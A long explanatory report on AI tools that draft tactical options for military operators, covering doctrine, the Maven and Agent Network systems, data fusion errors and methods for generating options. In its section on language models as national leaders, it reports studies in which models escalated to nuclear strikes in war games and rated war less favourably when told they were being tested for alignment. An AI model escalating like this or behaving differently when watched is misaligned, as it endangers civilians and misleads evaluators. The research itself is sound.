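# AI Tools That Offer Tactical Options to Military Operators: How They Work, How to Test Them and Who Answers for the Choice

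## What these tools are and who uses them

A military decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision but leaves a person to make it. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, for example to calculate how far an aircraft can fly on its remaining fuel. Newer ones process incoming reports, sensor data and orders, and offer several possible plans.

Suppose that missiles have cratered the runway at an air base while eight fighters are flying back to it, each with 25 to 50 minutes of fuel left. The air battle manager, the officer directing them, sees three plans on a screen. Under plan A, all eight land at the nearest military airfield, fifteen minutes away, which has parking space but no weapons or spare parts. Under plan B, the five with the least fuel land there, and the other three fly on to a larger base, 35 minutes away, where ground crews can rearm them.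 Under plan C, a tanker aircraft refuels all eight in the air, where they wait about two hours for engineers to repair the runway.

Each plan is a possible course of action, or option, that states who does what, where, when and with which resources. The three plans on the screen make up the option set. The air battle manager is the operator, the person who uses the tool and chooses an option, rejects it or passes it on. The commander has legal authority over the action and may be someone else, in another building or country.

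Which plan is best depends on the commander's intent as well as on fuel and distance. The intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired result, and subordinates choose their methods within it. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) requires the commander's first written version to give the purpose of the main activities and identify which risks the commander does and does not accept. Plan B looks good if the intent is to have some aircraft armed and flying again by nightfall, while plan A looks good if the intent is to lose no aircraft, whatever the delay. Software that holds no record of the intent can sort the plans by fuel or time, but not by how well they serve that intent.

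Military doctrine also sorts decisions by level. The tactical level covers the conduct of engagements, including the decision to divert eight aircraft. The operational level links engagements into campaigns, and moving the whole fighter force to other bases for the next month would be an operational decision. At the strategic level, a government chooses national aims, including whether to fight, so ministers would decide at this level whether the attack on the runway means war.

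### How a staff does the work by hand

Officers drew up and compared courses of action long before they had software to help. The sequence in NATO's planning doctrine, reissued in June 2026, is a fair picture of the manual method. The doctrine is mainly for the operational level, where planners have more time than an air battle manager does.

The planning group begins by analysing the mission. The commander then issues guidance, including the criteria for choosing among options later. Before proposing their own options, the planners work out what the adversary could do, including its most likely and most dangerous courses of action. Small teams then sketch tentative options, each with its main actions, their order and the forces they need.

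Every sketch has to pass five tests before the commander sees it:

- **Feasibility:** the time, space and resources are likely to be available.
- **Acceptability:** the likely gain is worth the cost, including casualties and collateral effects.
- **Completeness and compliance:** the option covers who, what, when, where, why and, to a limited extent, how, and it fits allied doctrine.
- **Exclusivity:** the option differs enough from the others to show its own advantages and disadvantages.
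- **Suitability:** the option accomplishes the mission and follows the commander's guidance.

Planners repair or drop any option that does not meet all five criteria. A Marine Corps University lesson gives nearly the same five for the US Marines and adds a second set that the commander picks, such as speed, limits on casualties or political considerations.

NATO calls all five "viability" tests, but the word also has a narrower sense: an option is viable if it could be carried out given fuel, time, weapons, weather and other limits. That is roughly NATO's feasibility test. A plan that is viable in this sense can still be foolish or unlawful, and a tool that checks only fuel and runway length does not check for either problem.

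The commander reviews the surviving sketches early and can rule some out, change them or add new ones. The staff then wargames each option, playing through an action, the adversary's reaction and the counter-action, to find where it could fail. The planners compare the options against the commander's criteria, often in a weighted table, and recommend one. The commander decides, and the staff turns the decision into orders. The Sri Lanka Navy teaches the same sequence in its doctrine, from wargaming to writing the plan.

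Commanders are given more than one option partly for institutional reasons. The 2017 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning*, since superseded, required US combatant commands (the large headquarters that each cover a region or function) to provide multiple feasible options, because the defence secretary and the most senior officer needed them for their own decisions. A staff that sends up one plan has in effect made the choice itself. The other reason lies in NATO's exclusivity test. Plan A's drawback, that it leaves eight fighters with nothing to fire, is easy to overlook until plan B is beside it, and three versions of plan A with slightly different landing times would not make it easier to see.

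As an exception, NATO allows a commander to direct the planners to develop a single option when a situation is urgent enough to need immediate action. Eight aircraft short of fuel would surely qualify. The case for software is strongest here, because a tool that drafts three plans in the time a staff needs for one removes much of the reason for the exception. The tool does not, however, give the operator more time to compare the plans.

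### Describing, recommending, offering and attacking

Software can be used at several points in this process, and people call nearly all of these uses "decision support". In *Coalition Operations*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Probasco, Mayo and Kahn define AI-enabled decision support as platforms that take in, analyse, display and share large and varied data. A tool can meet that definition without recommending anything. One that only describes the situation would show the air battle manager the crater, the eight aircraft and their fuel, and leave the planning to the people in the room. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control does at least this much. An account on DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes a single data platform that gives a real-time view of the battlefield.

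A tool that recommends one action gives the operator little to read, but an operator who doubts the recommendation has to think of an alternative without the tool's help. A tool that offers several options shows them side by side. How much this helps depends on whether the options differ in substance and on which ones the software discarded before the operator saw any.

Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention, and governments write separate weapons policy for such systems. With a decision-support system, a person decides whether to act on the output. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, warn against assuming too much from that person's presence. They use the word "support" because it is the common term, but they do not assume that the software supports anyone,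 since in many cases its use appears to diminish the human role. A person who approves whatever appears on the screen contributes very little to the decision, despite formally making it.

### From range calculators to language models

The older aids followed fixed rules. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and systems that help air defence crews detect objects in the sky. The same input always yields the same output, so an officer can check the answer by hand. Systems that learn from large amounts of data adapt better to new conditions, but it is often hard to trace how they reached an output.

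The US military's turn to machine learning can conveniently be dated to 2017, when Project Maven was launched. In *AI Transformation at the DOD*, an interview by the Washington think tank CSIS with the head of the Pentagon's AI office, the interviewer described Maven as a flagship effort to adopt AI. The best-known system to come out of the project is the Maven Smart System, whose main contractor is the software company Palantir. It combines separate data streams and intelligence reports for commanders and speeds up choosing and attacking targets.

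The Maven Smart System has moved from experiment to heavy use, including in combat. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. The war with Iran, which the US military calls Operation Epic Fury, began between those dates. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered the department to make Maven a formal programme by the end of the fiscal year. The ceiling on its contract had already risen above $1 billion in 2025. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited the system with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures are not evidence of how good the decisions were or how long anyone spent on each.

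NATO has its own version, NATO Maven. CSET reports that it received its first security accreditation after six months and full approval after a year, whereas accreditation on US networks can take eighteen months. NATO's planning doctrine of June 2026 allows planners to use mathematical models and simulations in wargaming, but cautions that the results indicate only trends, depend on the quality of the input data, and count as one factor among others.

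Large language models, which are AI models trained on text to produce text, became widespread in military offices only recently. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil service gives staff access to commercial models such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) puts the number of users at 1.5 million, presumably mostly for office work. *Securing America’s Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), written for the supplier Scale AI, compares the language models of the previous two years to clever junior staffers who summarise emails and draft memos.

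Scale and its competitors now sell agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks for a user, such as running a search on a schedule, rather than only answering questions. Tadross and Jonker, who work for the company building a planning project called Thunderforge, describe plans for its agents to run thousands of simulations overnight to test courses of action. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, which the Pentagon's AI office paid for, is also favourable. Its summary describes smaller, faster staffs producing better options more quickly than large traditional ones, but adds that people must still verify the recommendations and take over if networks fail. The US Air Force has run trials of option-generating software against human planners, which are better evidence than either publication.

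### Agent Network

The clearest official example of a tool meant to offer options is Agent Network, which the US Department of Defense announced on 25 June 2026. (The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War, and recent department documents use that name.) Agent Network is the second of seven "pace-setting projects" in the department's AI strategy. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads it together with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America.

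According to the Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents will continuously scan "defense intelligence and operational systems" and turn what they find into clearly presented options for commanders "within seconds". The two named suppliers are Palantir, which provides the command-and-control software that also underlies Maven, and Lumbra, a smaller firm led by former military and intelligence staff, which provides the software that coordinates the agents. The trade outlet MeriTalk adds that the agents will recommend courses of action, and that they will first be used for military decision-making and "predictive targeting".

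CDAO describes battle management and decision support on its project page as running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The intended scope therefore runs from the operational level down to single engagements, and one standard of checking is unlikely to suit both. CDAO also refers to "development and experimentation" on the same page, which suggests the project is at an earlier stage than "launched" implies.

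The department also says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. If this is accurate, the system is a decision-support tool. But its agents could still propose targets, and an agent that chooses the few options a commander sees has a large influence on the result, even if it doesn't select a target in the official sense.

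Outsiders disagree about how well such agents work. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, Vishal Sikka, a former executive of the software company SAP, argues that a language model performs a limited number of operations for each piece of text it handles, so it must fail on tasks that need more. Sikka wrote this in July 2025, and models have improved greatly since. His argument also applies less to an agent that hands the fuel calculation to an ordinary program. Another concern in the article seems to me harder to dismiss. An intelligence security official in the department, who does not work on Agent Network, conceded that keeping track of how every agent is performing is a major challenge.

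The public record is too thin to settle the matter. In its announcement, the department promised "rigorous testing" but gave no test results, and it did not name the language models inside the system or state the cost. The Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*, a trade summary from August 2026, says that two senior officials review the pace-setting projects every month, but it gives no findings from those reviews. The department has not explained how many options a commander will see, how the software ranks them, or whether the commander can look at rejected options. "Within seconds" could mean the time from an event on the ground to a set of options on the screen, or only the time the software takes after it receives a correct report.

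## Deciding which decisions suit the tool: tactical choices and the decision to go to war

A tool that sorts diversion plans well may not help a cabinet decide whether to go to war. The two decisions differ in at least six ways that affect how useful software can be. The table compares the decision on how to divert the eight fighters with the government's decision on whether to go to war over the attack on their runway.

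| | Diverting the fighters | Going to war |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | An air battle manager, using authority that a commander has delegated | A head of government or cabinet, in some countries with parliament's consent |
| Is the goal already given? | Yes, in the commander's intent | No; choosing the goal is much of the decision |
| Can anyone list the options? | Nearly all of them: the airfields within range, the tankers, waiting | No; talks, sanctions, threats, delay and limited force combine in endless ways |
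| How soon does feedback come? | Within an hour or two | Over months or years, and people go on arguing about what it meant |
| Can they reverse the choice? | Often, until fuel runs low | A government can stop fighting, but cannot undo the deaths or the other side's response |
| Do past data resemble the case? | Yes; air forces have records of many flights by the same aircraft | Hardly; wars are few, and each has its own causes, weapons and leaders |

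Whether a decision suits the tool depends most on whether its goal is already set. The air battle manager can get the goal from the commander, but ministers considering war may disagree about whether they want to deter the next attack, punish the last one, reassure an ally or keep the war from spreading. To rank their options, a tool would have to weight those aims, and whoever set the weights would have made a political decision on the cabinet's behalf.

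Decisions that give feedback also produce data. An air force can correct its fuel estimates because it finds out every day whether they were right, but a government never finds out what would have happened if it had made the opposite choice about a war.

These are two extremes, and many tactical decisions fall between them. Firing on an unidentified aircraft, for example, is a tactical choice with quick feedback, but it cannot be undone.

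### Two bodies of law

The two decisions also come under different law. *Jus ad bellum* governs whether a state may use force at all. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack until the Security Council has acted, and the Council can also authorise force. *Jus in bello*, or international humanitarian law, governs how the parties fight, including whom they may attack and how much harm to civilians they may risk.

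The law on going to war and the law on conduct in war apply independently. Soldiers whose government started an illegal war must still spare civilians, and a state acting in lawful self-defence can still commit war crimes. A legal check built for targeting covers conduct, such as what the target is, who is near it and which weapon would do least harm. An option could pass that check and still be an illegal attack on a country at peace.

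### Predicting fuel and predicting people

CSET's report on decision-support systems for commanders distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interactions. The fuel a fighter burns in 35 minutes depends on its weight, altitude, speed and the wind. Engineers have measured those relationships, and they do not change because an adversary has studied them. CSET warns that we have neither accurate models of human interactions nor directly observed data on them. Sensors cannot observe intentions directly, data on combat are scarce, and what sensors do detect may be meant to deceive. More computing power does not remove this uncertainty. The enemy's actions are partly unpredictable because the enemy may not have decided yet, and may decide differently after seeing what you do.

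Tactical problems involve both kinds of prediction. An operator can calculate whether plan B's three fighters have the fuel to reach the larger base, but has to guess whether the adversary will hit that base next. A tool that merges the two into one score makes the guess look as reliable as the fuel calculation. In tactical choices, the operator can often separate them again and rely mainly on the physical prediction. That is much harder in a decision to go to war, because nearly everything depends on how the adversary, its allies and one's own public respond.

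### Language models as national leaders

Several research groups have tested language models on this weaker kind of prediction by casting them as national leaders or their advisers. The best-known early study, now mainly of historical interest, is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each game, eight invented countries, all run by the same model, chose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike, over 14 simulated days. The study tested five models in three starting situations, with ten games for each combination, or 150 in all.

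No model de-escalated to a statistically significant degree in any of the three situations, and all of them tended to build up arms. GPT-3.5 was the most escalatory of the models with ordinary safety training. Even in games that began without a conflict, its average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26, on a scale that counts a peaceful action as -2 and a nuclear strike as 60. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of its actions in those games. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one, while a version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in about 7% of its actions. Rivera and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept, and much newer models have since replaced all five.

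The newer models did not clearly escalate less. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side. GPT-5.2 was restrained in its four open-ended games against the other two models and lost them all, but it escalated much further in its eight games with a time limit and won six.

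The rules of the game account for some of this. All-out nuclear war broke out three times, but a model chose it only once, and that was Gemini. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded but limited nuclear campaign in the other, and a rule that simulated accidents raised both to the maximum. The scoring also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side with the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and enough territory won the game, so a model that escalated may just have been playing well. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

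Models look more restrained when they answer one question at a time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of CSIS and Scale AI, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on what a nuclear-armed state should do in 76 escalation scenarios. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers. They recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

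Part of the gap between under 2% and 95% arises because each game contains many choices. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, a little under half of the games would contain at least one. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the rules and from models responding to each other's moves.

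The benchmark's most useful finding for buyers of decision-support tools may be that the models' answers were unstable. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, with the options in a new order each time. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model but also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency did not guarantee restraint. The researchers had no human answers, so it is unknown whether experts would have agreed more often with each other or with their own earlier answers.

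Wording also changes the models' answers considerably. In the Greenland crisis game of *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), framing the scenario around coercion raised the escalation rate across eight models from 10.7% to 28.6%. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that even the language of the prompt could matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch to a country that was already winning in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Five of the nine models launched in at least two thirds of runs in every language. These rates are weak evidence of how the models would advise a real government, because Touchent had built the game so that launching always won and the opponent could not retaliate, and the prompt never mentioned civilians.

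Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. He asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war, given five facts such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, each described only as high or low. For half of the 12,800 answers, the prompt also included the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". The average rating was 20.7 without that sentence and 7.3 with it, and every model's average fell. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models, while with it, civilian victims had the largest influence on 12. An evaluator who announces a safety test may therefore see a more cautious product than the one officers later use.

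Wording can also reduce a model's tendency to escalate, and the main counter-argument rests on this. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model that they expected to escalate readily. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, and turning down the setting that controls the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result is good evidence that the escalation in these games is not a fixed property of the models. But they tested only one model, with ten runs for each setting, and did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their aims, so the lower scores could reflect either prudence or passivity.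 If fewer than fifty words can lower the score this much, whoever writes the prompt is setting policy, even if nobody has assigned them that responsibility.

The escalation rates do not apply to a tool that diverts aircraft. The researchers gave each model a country, a rival and, nearly always, a menu that included war or nuclear weapons, while a diversion tool chooses among airfields. They did not test whether a model can calculate fuel or recognise a closed runway, and they left out the operator who would check its advice. Most used general-purpose models without the documents, instructions and separate calculating programs that a fielded product would have, and Jensen and colleagues warn that such a product may behave differently. A peaceful record in these games would not show that a tactical tool works, either. The instability is more likely to carry over wherever a language model drafts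 or ranks the options, and anyone can easily test for it by asking the same question several times in different words.

### Proposals for AI advice on going to war

Some researchers expect governments to use AI in these decisions anyway. Erskine and Miller (2026), introducing a journal issue on AI and the decision to go to war, discuss the prospect of AI increasingly entering states' decisions to use force, and say they mean technologies that already exist. *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025), funded by a grant from Australia's Department of Defence, makes policy recommendations on the subject, which Erskine also submitted to the UN Secretary-General.

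Elbaum and Panter list three likely uses in political and strategic decisions: summarising documents, predicting an adversary's moves and recommending actions. Officials can check a summary against the documents, but they can't check a prediction until the adversary acts. A recommendation rests on an assumed goal, which ministers are supposed to choose. More modest proposals would help the senior officers who advise ministers, for example by ranking or diagramming the military options they present, or by warning officials who are too exhausted to judge well. Ranking is the riskiest of these, because ministers could easily mistake a list of the best ways to fight for advice to fight.

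An estimate of the chance of winning would probably tempt a cabinet most. In the just-war tradition, which is moral thought about when war is permissible, a state should have a reasonable prospect of success before it fights. *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) examines what AI might do to that judgement. A figure such as "70% likely to succeed" would rest on guesses about how long the other side's population would endure and which allies would join, even though it would look like an answer to the moral question. There are hardly any comparable data to inform those guesses. The figure also assumes that someone has defined success.

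Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues, who oppose using language models to make such decisions. But these pledges cover only the final decision, not the software that drafts the options.

### How far the tactical label limits the risk

There is a good case that keeping a tool tactical keeps it safe. The air battle manager's orders already specify which forces to direct, where, and when they may fire, and choosing plan B cannot start a war. The worst outcome is the loss of eight aircraft and their pilots, which is grave but limited. Developers can replay old diversions and compare the tool's plans with what happened. Most importantly, they can restrict which actions the tool can propose, a restriction the models in the crisis games did not have. If the software can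 only assign aircraft to airfields and tankers, it cannot propose a strike, however a request is worded and however prone its language model is to escalation.

But "tactical" describes the size of an action, and a small action can have large effects. Suppose the nearest airfield for the eight fighters belongs to an ally and lies close to the adversary's border. The air battle manager's screen would show a short flight to a safe runway, but the adversary, watching on radar, could mistake it for the start of an attack from a new direction.

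Small choices also add up. US forces struck 13,000 targets with Maven's help. If a tool's ranking had led operators to a more forceful option for one in twenty of those targets, it would have changed about 650 strikes. That would have been enough to alter the character of a campaign without any single operator noticing or any commander deciding on it.

A tool labelled tactical may also come to be used for strategic decisions. CDAO's description of Agent Network already covers everything from campaign planning to single strikes. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes one design for the whole military planning process, with different wargaming models for different levels of unit. It cites simulations in which language models played opposing national leaders as a sign that such models could help in planning. That is a generous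 reading, since the models in those games often turned to nuclear weapons. In an everyday example from Elbaum and Panter, a staff officer at the US headquarters for Europe gives a language model data on Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter Russia. The officer could use the same software to ask where the troops are and how to threaten a nuclear power.

A border incident puts both arguments to the test. A patrol of twelve soldiers comes under fire from across a river that marks the border with a state their country is not fighting, and two are wounded. The tool at battalion headquarters shows the duty officer four options:

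- pull the patrol back behind a ridge;
- keep it in cover and send a medical helicopter along the near bank;
- return fire at the position across the river;
- strike an artillery post fifteen kilometres inside the other country, which could shell the helicopter.

The label fits pulling back and using the helicopter. The goal is clear, since everyone wants the patrol out alive, and the officer can judge both options mainly on distance, cover and flying time. Both keep the soldiers on their own side of the river, and the officer will soon know whether they are working. Returning fire is harder to classify. Armies generally allow soldiers to defend themselves, so the officer's standing rules probably cover it, but the rounds land on foreign soil and the other side may respond with heavier weapons.

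The label gives no protection in the case of the artillery post. The strike may be viable, and a tool that scores options by the danger to the patrol could well rank it first, because it removes the biggest threat to the helicopter. But it would also be a new attack on another state's territory, and the law on resorting to force governs whether shots across a river justify that. The International Court of Justice, in its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, distinguished an armed attack from a mere frontier incident, and lawyers still argue about where the line lies. A duty officer with ten minutes to act has neither the authority nor the information to decide whether the shots justify the strike.

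A fixed menu that keeps out reckless options also keeps out sensible ones. Software that builds plans from a list of friendly units and weapons will not suggest telephoning the liaison officer on the other side, though that might be the fastest way to stop the shooting, especially if it began by mistake. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed answers in a sample of their escalation scenarios, the models did so in 12 of 64 cases, typically to combine options or attach conditions to them.

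Repeated incidents make the problem worse. If there are forty a year and the tool slightly favours returning fire, the neighbouring government will see a policy of shooting back that the officer's own government has not adopted.

So it makes little sense to approve or reject the whole tool as "tactical". A commander could let it draft withdrawals and evacuations freely, and show options for returning fire only within the existing rules on self-defence. Any option that reaches further across the border would go to the level of command or government that can authorise it.

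### Questions that settle whether a decision is in scope

CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use a decision-support system. They have to do this before the shooting starts, for each type of decision, and to repeat it when conditions change. These questions should settle most cases:

1. Has someone with the authority already decided that force may be used here, against this opponent? If not, the tool should offer no option that uses force, beyond what the standing rules on self-defence allow.
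2. Who set the goal, and is it definite enough to rank options by? If ministers or commanders still disagree about it, the software can supply facts but should not rank anything.
3. Could any option cross a border, draw in another state, introduce a new kind of weapon or look like preparation for a larger attack? That option belongs with a higher authority, however small the unit that would carry it out.
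4. Could an experienced officer list the serious options, including waiting and talking to the other side, and can the tool produce all of them? If it can't, the operator needs to know what is missing.
5. How much of the ranking depends on what people will do in response? Where most of it does, the tool should show the physical calculations and leave the ranking to the staff.
6. Are there enough past cases with known outcomes, from conditions like today's, to show how often the tool is wrong? Without them, its use is an experiment, and the commander should treat it as one.
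7. If the choice turns out to be wrong, how soon will anyone know, and what could they still undo? The less they could undo, the more time and independent checking the decision needs beforehand.
8. How many times a week will operators make this choice, and who looks at the total? If nobody does, a small bias can become policy unnoticed.
9. What stops the same installation from answering a bigger question tomorrow? A line in the user manual is a weak answer. A technical limit on what the software can propose is a much better one.

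## Turning incoming information into candidate options

A tool's options can be no better than the information behind them. Before the air battle manager sees three plans for the eight fighters, the software collects reports, works out which ones describe the same thing, judges how far to rely on each, and turns the situation into a problem with a goal and limits. It then produces candidates, which are options that have not yet been scored or discarded. A mistake at an early step carries into every later one, and on the screen it usually looks like correct information.

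### From many reports to one picture

Data fusion is the combining of reports from different sources. For the diversion, the software needs the position and fuel of each fighter, the position of the tanker, the weather, and the state of every runway within range. Data links deliver some of this every few seconds, and someone has to type in the rest from a message or a phone call. The usual fault in collection is missing data. If the nearest airfield's feed of runway closures fails, the screen shows no closure, just as it would if the runway were open. A tool can prevent this confusion by showing when each feed last delivered data.

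The software next checks for duplicates. Two radars may detect the same fighter, so the software has to determine whether their reports describe one aircraft or two. If it gets this wrong when there are eight fighters, the operator may see nine or seven. If one is missing, none of the plans will include a runway for its pilot.

A fault of this kind contributed to the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 by the cruiser USS *Vincennes* on 3 July 1988, which killed everyone on board. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history, describes how the ship's computer had labelled the airliner track 4474. The frigate *Sides* was following the same aircraft as track 4131, and the computer merged the two records under 4131. It then reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the Navy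 jet, but the cruiser's own radar showed the airliner climbing. An operator had also attached a military identification signal, probably from a fighter on the ground, to the airliner. Other causes included a gunfight with small boats that was under way at the time. But when an answer is correct for the wrong aircraft, an operator can hardly detect the error without looking at the underlying track.

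Reports can also contradict each other. Suppose the larger base reports at 14:02 that its runway is open, and at 14:20 a passing pilot reports debris on it. If the software keeps only the base's report because the base is the more trusted source, the operator will see an open runway and no sign of a dispute. The operator needs both reports, because a call to the base could settle the matter in a minute.

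Every report also needs to show when somebody last observed its subject, not just when the message arrived or when a clerk last saved the record. A stale location looks the same as a current one, so the tanker's symbol may sit ten minutes' flight from the fighters although its position is forty minutes old and it has since flown well out of reach. Plan C then looks excellent, but the fighters will find no tanker when they arrive. How fast information goes stale depends on its subject. A tanker's position is useless within minutes, while a runway's length stays the same for years.

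A building's use can change without anyone updating the record. On 28 February 2026, a US missile strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on land that had once been part of a military compound. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting of an unreleased Pentagon inquiry, an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that 123 children were killed, while Just Security counts at least 165 dead, including teachers and parents.

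The published accounts show a gap in responsibility for checking the data, but not that software chose the school by itself. Some staff expected the Maven Smart System to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, Hindustan Times reports, while its supplier, Palantir, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it. Palantir later built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target. Before the first use, a buyer should settle whether the tool checks the age of its data and what the operator sees when a record is too old.

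Weighting sets how much each report should change an estimate. Suppose the operator puts the chance that the larger base's runway is damaged at 20%, and a report of damage is four times as likely if there is damage as if there is none. One such report raises the chance to 50%, and three independent reports raise it to 94%. But if the second and third messages only repeat the first pilot's radio call, the chance is still 50%. Software that counts messages instead of observers will show 94%, and the operator will mistake one pilot's report for strong confirmation.

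### Stating the problem

Besides a picture of the situation, the software needs a goal, such as having as many fighters as possible armed and flying by nightfall. It also needs limits, such as parking space and a rule that every aircraft must land with at least ten minutes of fuel left. Finally, it needs a list of permitted actions and some assumptions, for example that the adversary will not hit the larger base within the hour.

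Much of this is in written orders. In their 2026 design for automating the planning process, Park and colleagues propose using a language model to extract the stated and implied tasks, the purpose and the constraints from an order. They say this phase needs the most precision, and the diversion shows why. If the software records the goal as "land all aircraft as soon as possible", all its options will solve the wrong problem, however competently. The operator sees three plans that differ in landing times and taxi routes, but none leaves any fighter armed. When all the options share a feature that nobody asked for, the problem statement is the first thing to check.

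The software may also store the commander's intent without using it. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, built a small synthetic test for programs that generate options. During development, they found that the program saved the scenario's framing as a label but didn't use it to generate plans, so their first test of sensitivity to framing measured a change of exactly zero. After they fixed this, the change was 0.066 on their scale. An operator would have seen the correct intent displayed above options generated without it. An evaluator can easily check for this fault by changing the intent, running the tool again and seeing whether the options change.

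### Four ways to produce candidates

Once the problem is stated, the software can start producing candidate options. An operator may notice a bad option, such as one that sends the same fighter to two airfields, but cannot tell from the screen that the software missed a good one. The four main methods differ in which options they tend to miss.

The oldest method uses rules and templates. A rule might send any fighter with less than 45 minutes of fuel to the nearest open runway, and a template might split a group between two airfields and leave blanks for the numbers. Park and colleagues consider transparency and consistency with doctrine the method's main strengths. But in a situation that nobody foresaw, the operator gets either no option or a standard plan that doesn't fit.

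Mathematical search compares combinations instead. Each of the eight fighters can go to the nearest airfield, the larger base or the tanker, which gives 3 to the power of 8, or 6,561, possible assignments. Suppose all eight can reach the nearest airfield and the tanker, but only three have the 45 minutes of fuel, including the reserve, that the larger base requires. Those three still have three choices each and the other five have two, so 864 assignments remain. A computer can examine all of them almost instantly and prove which is best for the stated goal. For problems too large to check in full, some methods rule out whole groups of combinations at once.

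That proof covers only the problem as stated. If a parking limit is wrong, the software will return the plan that is best under the wrong limit. The three best assignments may also differ only in which of two fighters lands first. To offer real alternatives, the search needs a rule for how much the plans must differ, for example that each must send at least three fighters somewhere different.

In reinforcement learning, a program acts in a simulator many thousands of times and adjusts its behaviour to raise a score. After training, it responds quickly and can find moves that no planner thought to write down. However, its choices depend closely on the simulator. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *IFPV* that such programs often generalise poorly when new platforms, weapons or deployments appear. A program trained in a simulator where runways never close might keep choosing the same base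 after a strike closes its runway, and the operator would see a confident-looking plan with no sign that the program had never encountered this situation.

Neuro-symbolic methods try to make this kind of learning easier to inspect by combining a trained network with human-readable symbols. In *AI-Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro-symbolic Methods*, Harradon, Golan and colleagues (2024) wrote a small language of meaningful actions and observations, then trained a program to plan within it. The program has far fewer actions to consider, and people can interpret its plans. They tested it on standard control problems and on a version of the strategy game StarCraft II that they had extended with sea and undersea forces. They report running a simplified stand-in for the simulator about 10,000 times faster than real time. The program cannot propose actions that the hand-built language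 doesn't cover.

Language models can start from the order as an officer wrote it. They need no new training for each map, and an operator can correct them in plain words. They can also draw on ideas from a vast range of text, including some that a rule-writer would have left out. However, they can produce plans that read well but are impossible to carry out. Huang and colleagues list conflicting actions, exceeded resources and physically infeasible manoeuvres among the typical errors. For the diversion, a model might send a fighter with 30 minutes of fuel to a base 35 minutes away.

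### COA-GPT

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), from the US Army's research laboratory, was an early attempt to measure how well a language model could turn incoming information into options. Goecks and Waytowich used an existing model, GPT-4-Turbo, instead of training their own, and put everything it needed into the prompt. They used GPT-4-Vision when the input included a picture.

The text input described a mission to cross a river, destroy a hostile force and seize an objective. It gave the locations of four bridges and the type and exact coordinates of every unit on both sides. The picture version added a satellite image with the forces drawn on it.

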